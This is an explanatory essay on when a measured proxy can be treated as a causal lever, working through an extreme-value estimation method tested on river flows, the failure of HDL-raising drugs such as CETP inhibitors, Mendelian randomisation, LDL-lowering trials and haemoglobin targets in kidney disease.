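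The method therefore needs a monitoring variable, which Bodik and Thams call a safeguard. Every hidden cause that T and Y share must affect the safeguard strongly enough that an extreme value of the cause usually makes the safeguard extreme too. T itself must not affect the safeguard. The analyst keeps only the cases in which T is extreme and the safeguard is ordinary. In those cases, something other than a shared hidden cause probably made T extreme, much as in a natural experiment.

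In the simulations, the true effect of T on Y was 1 and the data had heavy tails. The new method based each estimate on only three extreme cases from a sample of between 10,000 and a million. When the assumptions of the standard methods held, those methods were more accurate with moderately heavy tails, but the new method did about as well as one of them with very heavy tails. When a hidden cause also affected the variable used by the standard method, that method's estimates were far from the true effect, while the new method's approached it. The same happened when the hidden cause acted through squared terms that the standard method did not model. The effect of T on Y was linear in every simulation.

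The method fails with normally distributed data. In such data, an extreme T usually comes from several moderately large influences acting together, and one of them can be the hidden cause. Random noise in the safeguard can then cancel the hidden cause's effect on it. Suppose that the hidden cause U and all the noise terms have variance 1, and that U adds one for one to T, to Y and to the safeguard. Among cases with T = 30 and a safeguard reading of zero, U averages 10. The ratio then overstates β by 10/30, or a third, and the error is the same at every value of T. Without a safeguard, the error would be a half. In the simulations with normal noise, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million hardly reduced the error.

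Between these cases, the method may work in theory but be useless in practice. Bodik and Thams tried it on distributions with progressively lighter tails. For one close to the normal, the theory guarantees the right answer given enough data, but even a million observations do not include values extreme enough for the guarantee to matter. The theory does not cover a proxy with a fixed maximum, such as an exam mark out of 100.

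### Forty pairs of river stations

Bodik and Thams then tested the method on American rivers, using daily flows from 1930 to 2024. They chose 40 pairs of upstream and downstream stations where the upstream flow had heavy tails. As on the Reuss, the true effect should be close to 1. As safeguards, they used the three nearest stations with no water connection to either station in the pair. They kept the days when flow at each of these three was below its own 75th percentile, then selected the 0.1% of those days with the highest upstream flow. This left a median of six days per pair.

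The median effect was 1.54 with ordinary regression and 1.05 with the new method, which was closer to 1 for 35 of the 40 pairs. A standard method that used two of the safeguard stations had a median of 1.12, but its estimates ranged from −2.1 to 10.1. On one stretch of the Juniata River in Pennsylvania, the ordinary estimate was 2.16 and the new one was 1.27. Selecting extreme days without a safeguard gave 2.09 there, and using stations from another basin as safeguards gave 1.72, so the choice of safeguard accounts for most of the improvement.

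The test more relevant to mistaken causal structure used 40 pairs of stations with no water flowing between them. The true effect is zero, but the stations in each pair share the same weather. The ordinary regression gave a median effect of 0.72 and the new method 0.34. The new method's estimates were closer to zero for 38 of the 40 pairs but did not reach it, probably because the safeguards missed some storms that hit both stations. An analyst who didn't know where the rivers ran would still have concluded that water from one station was reaching the other.

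This result also makes the 1.05 a little less impressive. Flood peaks flatten as they travel downstream, which lowers the ratio, and rain enters between stations, which raises it. Bodik and Thams ignored both effects. Some of the leftover influence of storms may have cancelled the flattening.

### A stable shape or no common cause

The main result of Bodik and Thams requires each unit of the proxy to have the same effect at every value. In a short extension, they allow the effect to follow a curve f(T), provided that f(t)/t approaches a limit as t grows. The method then recovers that limit.

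The extension covers a curve that bends once and then runs straight, but the limit of f(t)/t can be a poor guide to what happens near the bend. In world B, the outcome falls by 3 per unit beyond M = 8, so the limit is −3. At M = 12, f(t)/t is only −0.33, because it averages the effect from zero, including the part where M helped. If the outcome levels off at 8, the limit is 0, the same as for a proxy with no effect. For the flow formula used earlier, f(t)/t is 0.5 + 0.0075t, which has no limit because it grows forever.

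Estimating a bend from records requires the opposite assumption, that common causes have been controlled for. On the Reuss, the slope at extreme rainfall could be steeper because saturated ground lets more water through, or because the storms that bring the most rain to one weather station also bring unusually heavy rain to the rest of the catchment. Bodik adjusted for the previous day's weather, which doesn't measure the storm's extent.

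Someone could try to remove that common cause by keeping only days of extreme local rain on which neighbouring valleys stayed fairly dry. But the ratio of flow to rain on those days would combine the shallow and steep parts of the curve into one number. Fitting a line with its own intercept to those days, which Bodik and Thams also consider, might recover the slope at the top of the records. With half a dozen days, the estimate would be very imprecise, and extending it to 120 mm would still assume that the relation stays straight that far. If the ratios form separate clusters, Bodik and Thams note, the reason may be a common cause that the selection failed to remove or an effect that differs between days, so it would be unclear which assumption had failed.

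Researchers can't set rainfall to 120 mm to test a prediction, but they can set the value of many other proxies. Bodik's second application concerns blast furnace slag, which strengthens concrete up to a point but can weaken it in excess. Across 1,030 batches, an ordinary regression gives a gain of 0.08 megapascals for each extra kilogram per cubic metre. Going from 359 kg, the highest amount in the records, to 400 kg should therefore add about 3.3 megapascals. Bodik's method instead predicts a loss of 4.5, with a margin of 2.6. The records contain no batches between 220 and 359 kg, and engineers may have used more slag when the other ingredients were poor, which would make slag look harmful. Mixing batches at 359 and 400 kg from the same ingredients would measure the change directly and avoid both problems.

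## HDL cholesterol, a strong predictor that did not work as a lever

Doctors have used drugs to change HDL cholesterol in trials covering tens of thousands of patients. High-density lipoproteins (HDL) are particles that collect cholesterol from the body's tissues and carry it to the liver for disposal. Low-density lipoproteins (LDL) carry cholesterol that can build up in artery walls. The standard blood test for HDL measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles hold, not how fast they remove it. That measurement, called HDL below, is the proxy here, and the goal is less heart disease.

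The belief that HDL protects the heart came mainly from cohort studies, in which researchers measure people and then record who falls ill. The review *HDL cholesterol* traces this belief to the Framingham study in the United States. *Age- and Gender-Normalized Coronary Incidence and Mortality Risks* describes a later analysis of 104,961 Europeans without heart disease. For each extra 0.5 mmol/L of HDL (about 19 mg/dL), the rate of cardiovascular death was 24% lower in men and 40% lower in women. The researchers adjusted for age, total cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and body mass index.

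Some evidence also suggested that raising HDL would help. CETP is a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. In 1990 researchers reported that people born without working CETP had very high HDL and, according to *Obicetrapib* (Chang, Laffin and colleagues, 2024), less coronary disease. Drug companies began to develop CETP inhibitors, which block the protein.

### Five drugs that raised HDL

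The first large trial tested torcetrapib in 15,067 patients. After a year the drug had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. But major cardiovascular events were 25% more common on torcetrapib than on placebo, and more patients died. In 2006 the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial.

Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and systolic blood pressure rose by about 5 mm Hg. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra deaths mainly to this effect, which came from torcetrapib's own chemistry and not from blocking CETP. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, estimate from genetic data that each extra mm Hg raises the odds of coronary disease by 3.7%. By a rough calculation, an extra 5 mm Hg would raise the odds by about 20% (1.037⁵ ≈ 1.20). That figure reflects lifelong differences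 in blood pressure, so it probably overstates the effect in a trial that ended early.

The treatment also raised blood pressure, independently of its effect on HDL, so the trial can't show that raising HDL is harmful or that it has no effect. The harm from higher blood pressure may have hidden a benefit from raising HDL.

Dalcetrapib came closer to changing HDL alone, raising it moderately with no significant effect on LDL. In 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency, the hazard ratio was 1.04, meaning the event rate was 4% higher on the drug than on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2012 because the drug was not working.

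| CETP inhibitor | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | moderate rise | no significant change | no reduction (hazard ratio 1.04) |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% (probably overstated) | no reduction |
| Anacetrapib | +102% | −17% | 9% fewer |

Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL in high-risk patients without reducing events, and investigators stopped the trial after a median of 26 months. The result also seems to count against lowering LDL, which apparently fell by 31%. Chang and colleagues think the true fall was smaller. Laboratories often calculate LDL from other measurements, including triglycerides (another blood fat), and the calculation can exaggerate how much CETP inhibitors such as evacetrapib lower it. In the anacetrapib trial, one method showed a 41% fall in LDL, while physically separating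 the particles showed a 17% fall.

Niacin, a vitamin that works differently from the CETP inhibitors, can raise HDL by nearly 35% (Morvaridzadeh, Zoubdane and colleagues, 2024, *High-Density Lipoprotein Metabolism and Function in Cardiovascular Diseases*). *CANHEART* lists extended-release niacin among the HDL-raising drugs that failed to improve outcomes in large trials.

In a trial of more than 30,000 patients, anacetrapib did reduce the combined rate of coronary deaths, heart attacks and procedures to reopen arteries, by 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 15%). Cardiovascular deaths as a whole did not fall. Nicholls and Nelson (2025), in *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy*, credit the benefit to the fall in non-HDL cholesterol, which includes LDL.

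The benefit was also far smaller than the cohort studies would predict if raising HDL lowered risk. Doubling HDL from 40 to 80 mg/dL adds about 1 mmol/L. At the rate for European men, 0.76 times the risk of cardiovascular death for each additional 0.5 mmol/L, this should multiply the risk by 0.76² = 0.58, a fall of 42%. A few years of treatment might not produce the full effect of a lifelong difference in HDL, but these trials show little sign of even a modest part of it.

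### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

A drug trial lasts a few years, and its result includes the drug's other effects. Mendelian randomisation avoids the first problem and sometimes the second. People have two copies of most genes and pass one at random to each child. If a father has one copy of a variant that raises HDL, each of his children has an even chance of inheriting it, whatever the family eats or earns. Those who inherit it have somewhat higher HDL for life than they would have had without it, so comparing them with those who don't is something like running a trial. Later illness can't change the variant, which also removes the worry that disease lowered HDL.

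To use a variant in this way, researchers have to assume three things:

- The variant really changes the proxy.
- It is unrelated to other causes of the disease. This can fail if people of different ancestry differ both in how often they carry the variant and in how they live.
- It affects the disease only through the proxy. This can fail because many variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy.

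If the assumptions hold, dividing the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the proxy gives the proxy's effect on the disease. The variant's effect on the disease is expressed as the logarithm of an odds ratio, where the odds ratio is the odds of disease in carriers divided by the odds in non-carriers.

In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) tested whether raising HDL prevents heart attacks by studying a variant of the gene LIPG. The variant weakens an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carried it, and according to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* it raised their HDL by about 0.29 standard deviations. In cohort studies, each additional standard deviation of HDL was associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 for heart attack. If HDL itself lowered the risk by that much, carriers should have had an odds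 ratio of 0.62 to the power 0.29, or 0.87. Among 20,913 people with heart attacks and 95,407 without, the odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11.

Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants into a genetic score for HDL. The odds ratio for heart attack was 0.93 per standard deviation increase in HDL, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.26, so genetically higher HDL was not clearly associated with fewer heart attacks. A similar score for LDL gave an odds ratio of 2.13, in the same direction as the 1.54 found in cohort studies.

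The 2012 study's intervals are too wide to show that HDL has no effect, although many people took the study as proof of that. Converted to a full standard deviation of HDL, the LIPG interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.43, which barely excludes the cohort figure of 0.62 and is compatible with a large benefit.

Larger data sets have since changed the LIPG result. Thomas and colleagues compared 122,733 people with coronary disease and 424,528 without. They found an odds ratio of 0.90 for the same variant (interval 0.86 to 0.95), or 0.64 per standard deviation of HDL, almost exactly what the cohorts had predicted. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links the variant to higher triglycerides, which casts doubt on the third assumption. But higher triglycerides should raise the risk of heart disease, so they can't easily explain why carriers have less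 of it.

Thomas and colleagues found that variants in LCAT and LIPC that raise HDL also raise the risk of coronary disease, with an odds ratio of 1.28 per standard deviation for each gene. The LIPG variant alone would suggest the opposite, that raising HDL lowers the risk. The LCAT variants should be an especially clean test because they change HDL with little effect on the other blood fats.

If HDL cholesterol itself protected arteries, and each variant worked only by raising it, the variants in all three genes should be protective. Thomas and colleagues suggest that arteries are protected by the removal of cholesterol from their walls, and that HDL cholesterol tends to rise when removal improves. On this account, weakening the LIPG enzyme may change HDL particles in a way that helps them remove cholesterol. The LCAT and LIPC variants leave more cholesterol in the particles without speeding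 up its removal from artery walls. A CETP inhibitor might have much the same effect, since it stops HDL from passing its cholesterol on.

That would make HDL a case of mistaken causal structure, because the removal process would cause both high HDL and healthy arteries. Data from two American cohorts are consistent with the idea that total HDL is too crude a target. *Apolipoprotein C-III as a Potential Modulator* separates HDL that carries a protein called apoC-III from HDL that doesn't. Each additional standard deviation of HDL without the protein was associated with a 34% lower risk of coronary disease, while each additional standard deviation of HDL with it was associated with an 18% higher risk. Two drugs could therefore raise total HDL equally but leave patients with quite different mixtures of the two types.

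Thomas and colleagues conclude that HDL has a causal effect on coronary disease, but that the effect depends on the gene and mechanism. They combined 1,492 genetic variants and accounted for the variants' effects on LDL, triglycerides, weight, diabetes and blood pressure. Higher HDL was still associated with less coronary disease, with an odds ratio of 0.87 per standard deviation. This average over many mechanisms is of limited use in choosing a drug, because the drug will raise HDL by only one mechanism, and some mechanisms appear to do harm.

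### Why deaths rise at very high HDL

*HDL cholesterol* also reports that risk in the cohorts stops falling above about 60 mg/dL, and that among more than a million US veterans the death rate was lowest near 50 mg/dL and higher on both sides. Someone could read this U-shape as regime breakdown and conclude that the drugs failed because they raised HDL too far.

Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely high HDL cholesterol paradoxically increases the risk of all-cause mortality*, found a similar curve among Korean adults without diabetes. Among men, the yearly death rate per 1,000 was 5.8 for those with HDL below 40 mg/dL, 4.5 between 40 and 60, 5.3 between 60 and 80, and 7.8 above 80. The top group had only 675 men and 60 deaths.

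In the top group, 88% of the men were current drinkers, compared with 74% in the group between 40 and 60. They also had higher blood pressure and higher levels of a liver enzyme that can indicate damage. Their hazard ratio was 1.76 before adjustment for such differences and 1.31 after it, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.71, so the measured differences account for more than half of the excess. Unmeasured differences could account for the rest. For example, the categories "never", "former" and "current" drinker don't separate a man who has one beer a week from a man who drinks heavily every day.

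The death rate can follow a U-shaped curve across HDL levels even if HDL has no effect at any level. Suppose that in a made-up population, people with metabolic illness tend to have low HDL and die at a rate of 8 per 1,000 a year. Heavy drinkers tend to have high HDL and die at a rate of 10, and everyone else dies at a rate of 4.

| HDL | Metabolic illness | Heavy drinkers | Everyone else | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
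|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 50% | 6.0 |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 85% | 4.7 |
| High | 0% | 50% | 50% | 7.0 |

A drug that moved everyone into the middle row would save no lives, because it would not change the illness or the drinking. In this example, each arm of the U has its own common cause. A U-shape in real data could also come from a mixture, with a true effect on one arm and a common cause on the other, and the curve alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

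Another proposed explanation is that rare mutations both raise HDL and damage health, but this probably accounts for only a minority of cases. In *Genetic testing in individuals with extreme HDL-C levels*, Ølnes, Teigen and colleagues (2026) sequenced six HDL genes in 198 Norwegians with at least one HDL reading of 3.0 mmol/L (116 mg/dL) or more, and found a likely genetic cause in about 5% of them.

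The drug trials are better evidence about the right-hand arm because researchers raised HDL themselves. An average response to evacetrapib would have raised a patient's HDL from 45 to about 105 mg/dL. Evacetrapib failed for lack of benefit, and patients on anacetrapib, which doubled HDL, had fewer events. If very high HDL were as harmful as the Korean curve suggests, these trials should have shown some sign of harm, although the fall in LDL may have offset part of it. On the left-hand arm, if HDL protected people up to some limit, dalcetrapib's moderate rise in HDL should have helped, but it didn't.

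### LDL, where the genes and the drugs agree

Unlike HDL, LDL has support from both genetic studies and drug trials as a cause of cardiovascular disease. Nicholls and Nelson review four classes of drug that lower LDL in different ways. Statins and bempedoic acid block different steps in the liver's production of cholesterol. Ezetimibe blocks its absorption in the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver to clear LDL from the blood. For each class, people who inherit a less active version of the drug's target have less cardiovascular disease. The drugs also reduced cardiovascular events. Adding ezetimibe to a statin cut them by 6.4%, bempedoic acid by 13%, and the PCSK9 inhibitors evolocumab and alirocumab by 15% each.

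The agreement matters because any one of these drugs could have worked through an effect other than lowering LDL. Statins also reduce inflammation, for instance, and some researchers think this accounts for part of their benefit. Ezetimibe on its own doesn't reduce the usual marker of inflammation. Bempedoic acid does, but it makes gout more likely. It would be a considerable coincidence if four drugs with such different side effects each helped through a different effect unrelated to LDL, and four sets of genetic variants showed the same pattern. The agreement doesn't prove that the cholesterol inside LDL does the damage, since the number of particles may matter more. But someone who lowers LDL by any of these methods can expect a lower risk of a heart attack.

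In the evolocumab trial, event rates kept falling with LDL even at very low levels, where the relation could have changed. The patients with the lowest levels had no more adverse events than others, and tests of thinking and memory showed no harm. In the alirocumab trial, doctors reduced the dose or switched patients to placebo, without telling them, if their LDL fell below 15 mg/dL. These patients also had fewer cardiovascular events.

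This evidence is weaker than the main trial results. The investigators randomised patients to a drug or a placebo, not to a particular LDL level, so patients who reached very low levels may have differed in other ways, such as how reliably they took their medicine. The alirocumab trial also provides little evidence about the effects of spending years below 15 mg/dL, because the investigators moved patients out of that range by design.

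*Comparison of Conventional Lipoprotein Tests and Apolipoproteins* reports a U-shaped relation between total cholesterol and fatal cardiovascular disease among people in the UK Biobank cohort who were not taking statins. A doctor who used that curve to guide treatment might have expected deeper cholesterol lowering to cause deaths, but the LDL trials so far show no sign of this. The comparison isn't exact, because total cholesterol includes HDL.

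### What obicetrapib could settle

A fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is now in an outcome trial called PREVAIL, which began in March 2022 and had enrolled more than 9,500 patients with cardiovascular disease by April 2024. In an earlier trial of 120 people already on statins, 10 mg a day raised HDL by 165% and lowered LDL by 51%, this time measured by the more reliable method. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), which is developing the drug, presents it as a treatment for lowering LDL.

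The outcome of PREVAIL is not yet known. According to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, the company expects enough events for an interim analysis by the end of 2026, and an independent board should review them in the first quarter of 2027. The trial will run to the end of 2027 unless that review leads to an early stop. The company has reported 21% fewer major events over one year in another trial, BROADWAY. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because BROADWAY had 2,532 participants and was designed mainly to measure LDL after 12 weeks.

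A benefit in PREVAIL would not by itself show that raising HDL prevents events. The company first designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in events and later enlarged it to detect 15%. The PCSK9 inhibitors achieved a 15% reduction by lowering LDL, so obicetrapib could do the same even if raising HDL had no effect. A much larger benefit than other drugs achieve for the same fall in LDL would be more suggestive, but HDL would still not be the only possible explanation. Obicetrapib also lowers lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, although the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the first large trial of a drug aimed at that particle found no benefit. To isolate the effect of HDL, researchers would need a drug that raises it as much as obicetrapib does without changing the other particles. Dalcetrapib came closest, but it raised HDL much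 less.

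## Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease, where moderate treatment helped and full correction harmed

Drugs that raised HDL did patients little good, but drugs that raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, help people with kidney disease. However, when investigators aimed for normal haemoglobin levels, patients did not live longer, and some trials found serious harm.

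Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Red cells also die sooner in kidney disease, and many patients lack the iron to make new ones. The resulting shortage of haemoglobin, called anaemia, leaves people tired and short of breath. Its prevalence rises as kidney function declines, from 1% among patients whose kidneys filter 60 ml a minute to between 33% and 67% among those whose kidneys filter less than 15 ml, according to *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Teehan and Benz, 2011).

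Since the 1980s doctors have replaced the missing hormone with manufactured versions such as epoetin and darbepoetin, called erythropoietin drugs below. Before that they relied largely on blood transfusions, which can transmit viruses and can prime the immune system to reject a later kidney transplant. *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* (Mikhail, Brown and colleagues, 2017), a British guideline, recommends the drugs to avoid transfusions and improve quality of life. Its haemoglobin target of 10 to 12 g/dL is only a partial correction, since doctors usually count men below 13 and women below 12 as anaemic.

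Randomised trials support both benefits. Teehan and Benz describe a 1991 trial in which 117 patients received either erythropoietin or a placebo, and those on the drug gained energy and capacity for work. In a 1995 trial, patients improved in physical function, social activity and thinking. Some of these early trials aimed for haemoglobin levels above today's target range, so they don't show that the benefit to daily life stops at 12 g/dL.

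Cohort studies raised the hope that more haemoglobin would also lengthen life. *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events* (Strippoli, 2010) cites studies in which patients below 11 g/dL had a 20% to 70% higher risk of death than patients averaging 11. *The Korean Clinical Research Center for End-Stage Renal Disease Study* cites another study, of 58,058 patients on haemodialysis (treatment in which a machine filters the blood). In that study, levels below 11.5 g/dL were associated with more deaths, even after adjustment for inflammation, nutrition and drug doses.

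The cohorts gave less reason to raise haemoglobin further. In the studies that Strippoli cites, patients above 12 g/dL went to hospital less often but didn't live longer, and the 1,276 Korean patients showed no apparent gain in survival above 11 g/dL. Still, the argument for full correction, as *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia* describes it, was that if anaemia makes patients sicker and partial correction helps, full correction should help more. Haemoglobin was a proxy for the goal of a longer life with fewer heart attacks and strokes.

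### Trials that aimed for normal haemoglobin

Four large trials tested this reasoning by randomly assigning patients to a higher or a lower target.

| Trial | Patients | Targets (g/dL) | Main result, higher against lower target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Haematocrit (1998) | 1,233 on haemodialysis, with heart disease | 13–15 or 9–11 | Death or heart attack: risk ratio 1.3, not statistically significant |
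| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 or 11.3 | Death, heart attack, stroke or admission for heart failure: hazard ratio 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) |
| CREATE (2006) | 603 not on dialysis | 13–15 or 10.5–11.5 | 58 cardiovascular events against 47, not statistically significant |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | 13, or placebo with the drug only below 9 | Death or cardiovascular event: hazard ratio 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) |

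The investigators in the Normal Haematocrit trial expected the higher target to reduce deaths, and stopped early once a benefit had become very unlikely. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, re-examined the trial and found no gain in quality of life either. (He counts 1,265 randomised patients, slightly more than the original publication.)

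CHOIR also ended early, after a median follow-up of 16 months. By then 125 of the 715 patients with the higher target had suffered one of the main events, compared with 97 of the 717 with the lower target. Quality of life was similar in the two groups.

In CREATE, more events occurred in the group with the higher haemoglobin target. Strippoli gives the relative risk as 0.78, which probably compares the lower target with the higher. If so, the relative risk for the higher target is about 1.28, close to the CHOIR figure, although the trial was too small to distinguish this from no effect. Patients with the higher target reported better general health and physical function, but they also started dialysis sooner.

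In TREAT, darbepoetin made no clear difference to the main outcome in the table or to the other main outcome, which combined death and kidney failure. But 5% of patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 2.6% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.92, interval 1.38 to 2.68). Fewer patients needed a transfusion on darbepoetin than on placebo (14.8% against 24.5%).

*Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2012) combined 24 trials. In those where both groups received erythropoietin drugs, the higher haemoglobin target raised the risk of death by 18% (interval 2% to 37%).

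The gains from treatment are in energy and transfusions, while the harms are in strokes, heart disease and deaths. A single curve, with patients doing better up to about 12 g/dL and worse beyond it, like world B in the constructed example, would therefore combine different outcomes. These trials don't show that partial correction lengthens life. Zhou and colleagues found a risk ratio for death of 1.04 when they compared treatment with no treatment, but nearly nine in ten of those patients came from TREAT, which aimed at 13 g/dL. The cohorts' link between haemoglobin and survival could therefore come largely from a common cause, even at moderate levels.

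### Three explanations for the harm

Raising haemoglobin to a higher target requires more erythropoietin. Strippoli reports that in the earlier trials, patients with high targets received 20,000 to 30,000 units a week, while those with low targets received 0 to 10,000. The trials therefore tested the combined effect of a higher haemoglobin level and a higher dose.

If high haemoglobin is itself harmful, this is a regime breakdown, provided that haemoglobin does help at lower levels. Harm is plausible because blood with more red cells is thicker. The main evidence against it comes from patients who have high haemoglobin without treatment. McMahon, Cai and colleagues (2012), in *Mortality in dialysis patients may not be associated with ESA dose*, followed 302 dialysis patients for two years. The 35 who needed no erythropoietin drug had an average haemoglobin of 13.4 g/dL, and their death rate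 was no higher than the other patients'. But they were the youngest group, with an average age of 53, so their better health could have hidden some harm.

Alternatively, the drug may cause the harm through a side effect, as torcetrapib probably did by raising blood pressure. Birnie, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients*, list several proposed mechanisms, including blood clots, stickier platelets, high blood pressure and faster tumour growth. Strokes increased in TREAT without an evident difference in blood pressure between the groups, which makes clotting a more likely mechanism there. According to *Erythropoietin Action in Stress Response, Tissue Maintenance and Metabolism*, erythropoietin also had adverse effects in patients who received it for strokes or heart disease and were not anaemic. That suggests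 the drug can harm patients who have no anaemia to correct, but it may have raised their haemoglobin too.

*Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in oncology*, a review of trials in cancer patients, adds an argument based on patients whose haemoglobin hardly rises in response to the drug. If the extra deaths are among these patients, and clots are the cause, then the drug must promote clots in some way that doesn't depend on haemoglobin. The argument is valid, but both premises are uncertain.

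The remaining explanation is that illness leads to both high doses and death. Inflammation weakens the response to erythropoietin, so doctors aiming for a haemoglobin target keep increasing the dose for the sickest patients. *Optimal and continuous anaemia control in a cohort of dialysis patients* reports that Swiss patients with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL received an average of 255 units per kilogram a week, while those at or above 11 g/dL received 137.

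McMahon and colleagues found the same pattern and tried to remove the effect of illness. The 18 patients who stayed below 11 g/dL despite high doses were older and had more inflammation, and 56% of them died within two years. After adjustment for age, inflammation, vascular disease and time on dialysis, neither dose nor haemoglobin was significantly associated with death, and the researchers concluded that dose contributes little. Their data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.001 for each extra unit per kilogram a week, with an interval from 0.996 to 1.006. That interval is narrow because it describes a one-unit difference in dose. For a difference of 200 units, it extends from less than half the risk to more than three times the risk (0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45 and 1.006²⁰⁰ ≈ 3.3).

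Illness alone also can't explain the trial results. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of very sick patients, so a difference between the groups must come from something the higher target led doctors to do. Illness may still determine who gets hurt, because a patient who responds poorly and has a target of 13.5 will receive repeated doses aimed at a level he may never reach.

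The right treatment depends on which explanation is correct. If high haemoglobin does the damage, a doctor should reduce the dose for a patient who reaches 12.5 g/dL, even if that dose is already very small, while a patient stuck at 9.5 g/dL on a large dose is probably safe. If large doses do the damage, the second patient's dose should be reduced and the first patient is probably safe.

### Why the level a patient reaches is misleading

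Looking at the patients who reached a high haemoglobin level seems an easy way to choose between these explanations. In both the Normal Haematocrit trial and CHOIR, the group with the higher target did worse. But *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in oncology* reports that within each group, the patients who reached higher levels did better. Someone could conclude that high haemoglobin is good for patients and that only failing to reach it is dangerous.

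A made-up trial shows the problem with this. In each group, half the patients are robust and respond well to the drug, while the other half are frail, respond poorly and die more often whatever their treatment. The higher target raises everyone's risk of death by a fifth.

| Assigned target | Patients | Level reached | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 g/dL | Robust | 11.0 | 10% |
| 11 g/dL | Frail | 10.0 | 30% |
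| 13.5 g/dL | Robust | 13.5 | 12% |
| 13.5 g/dL | Frail | 11.5 | 36% |

Comparing the groups by target correctly shows that the higher target increased deaths, from 20% to 24%. Within each group, however, patients with more haemoglobin die only a third as often. Ignoring the targets and comparing everyone above 13 g/dL with everyone else gives death rates of 12% and about 25%. High haemoglobin then appears to halve the risk of death, even though aiming for it increased the risk for both robust and frail patients.

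The investigators randomised the target, so it did not depend on the patients' health, but the level each patient reached depended on both the target and how well the patient's body responded. Health is then a common cause of high haemoglobin and survival, as in a cohort study. Analysts who sort patients by the level they reached therefore lose the protection of random assignment, even with data from a randomised trial. The evidence on patients who reached very low LDL had the same weakness.

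Sorting patients by the dose they received causes the opposite error. Frail patients get more of the drug and are more likely to die, so the drug looks more dangerous than it is. This weakens the best-known evidence against large doses. A later analysis of CHOIR linked worse outcomes both to high doses and to failure to reach the target. *Initial responsiveness to darbepoetin alfa and its contributing factors* describes such analyses of CHOIR and TREAT as suggesting that the dose and the patients' condition matter, rather than haemoglobin itself. That may be right, but the patients on high doses were also the ones who responded poorly, and researchers can adjust only for illness that the records capture.

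### What British dialysis records add

Birnie and colleagues tried to compare targets without making this mistake. They used the records of 8,628 haemodialysis patients treated at ten British centres between 2004 and 2016. They excluded patients with marked resistance to the drug, meaning those below 8 g/dL despite a high dose, and considered only treatment plans that kept darbepoetin at or below 150 micrograms a week. Their method imitates a randomised trial:

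1. Make two copies of each patient's record and assign each copy to a different target range. Both groups then start with exactly the same people.
2. Follow the copies month by month, and drop a copy when the patient's dose no longer fits the plan for its assigned range.
3. Give extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble the dropped ones, so that the group still represents everyone who started.

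The analysis compares plans for choosing doses, so a patient whose haemoglobin stays low still counts under the plan that his doses matched. If doctors changed doses for a reason that nobody recorded, the weights can't correct for it.

The hazard ratio for death over eight months was 0.92 (interval 0.75 to 1.12) for a haemoglobin target of 10.5 to 12.5 g/dL compared with 9.5 to 11.5. So the slightly higher range probably didn't raise deaths by much more than a tenth, and it may have lowered them. This has some practical relevance because a 2026 international guideline recommends staying below 11.5. But the two plans differed little in practice. By the fifth month, average haemoglobin differed by only about 0.3 g/dL, and the average dose was 39 micrograms a week compared with 35.

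The comparison with a target of 12.5 to 14.5 g/dL is much weaker. Few doctors had treated patients that way, and only 8% of the copies assigned to this range remained after eight months. Their average haemoglobin was 11.9 g/dL, still below the target range. A few patients had such large weights that Birnie and colleagues had to cap them to get a stable result. With the loosest cap, the hazard ratio was 1.20 (interval 0.94 to 1.54). It fell to 1.11 and then 1.03 with stricter caps, and was 0.95 without weighting. Stricter caps make the estimate steadier but correct less for the patients who dropped out. The rise from 0.95 to 1.20 may therefore reflect a real harm that was hidden without weighting, or it may depend on a few unusual patients.

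Birnie and colleagues suggest that a modestly higher target may be safe if doctors avoid excessive doses. Their results are compatible with that, but every target range had the same dose cap, so the study can't show that the cap made the higher range safe.

### Separating the level from the dose

To separate the effects of high haemoglobin from those of the erythropoietin drug, investigators could assign patients to a target of 11 or 13 g/dL and, independently, to either the drug or a treatment that raises haemoglobin in a different way. If high haemoglobin itself does harm, the higher target should be worse with both treatments. If the drug does the harm, the higher target should be worse only for patients taking it. Very sick patients would be spread evenly across all four groups, as long as analysts compared patients by the group they were assigned to.

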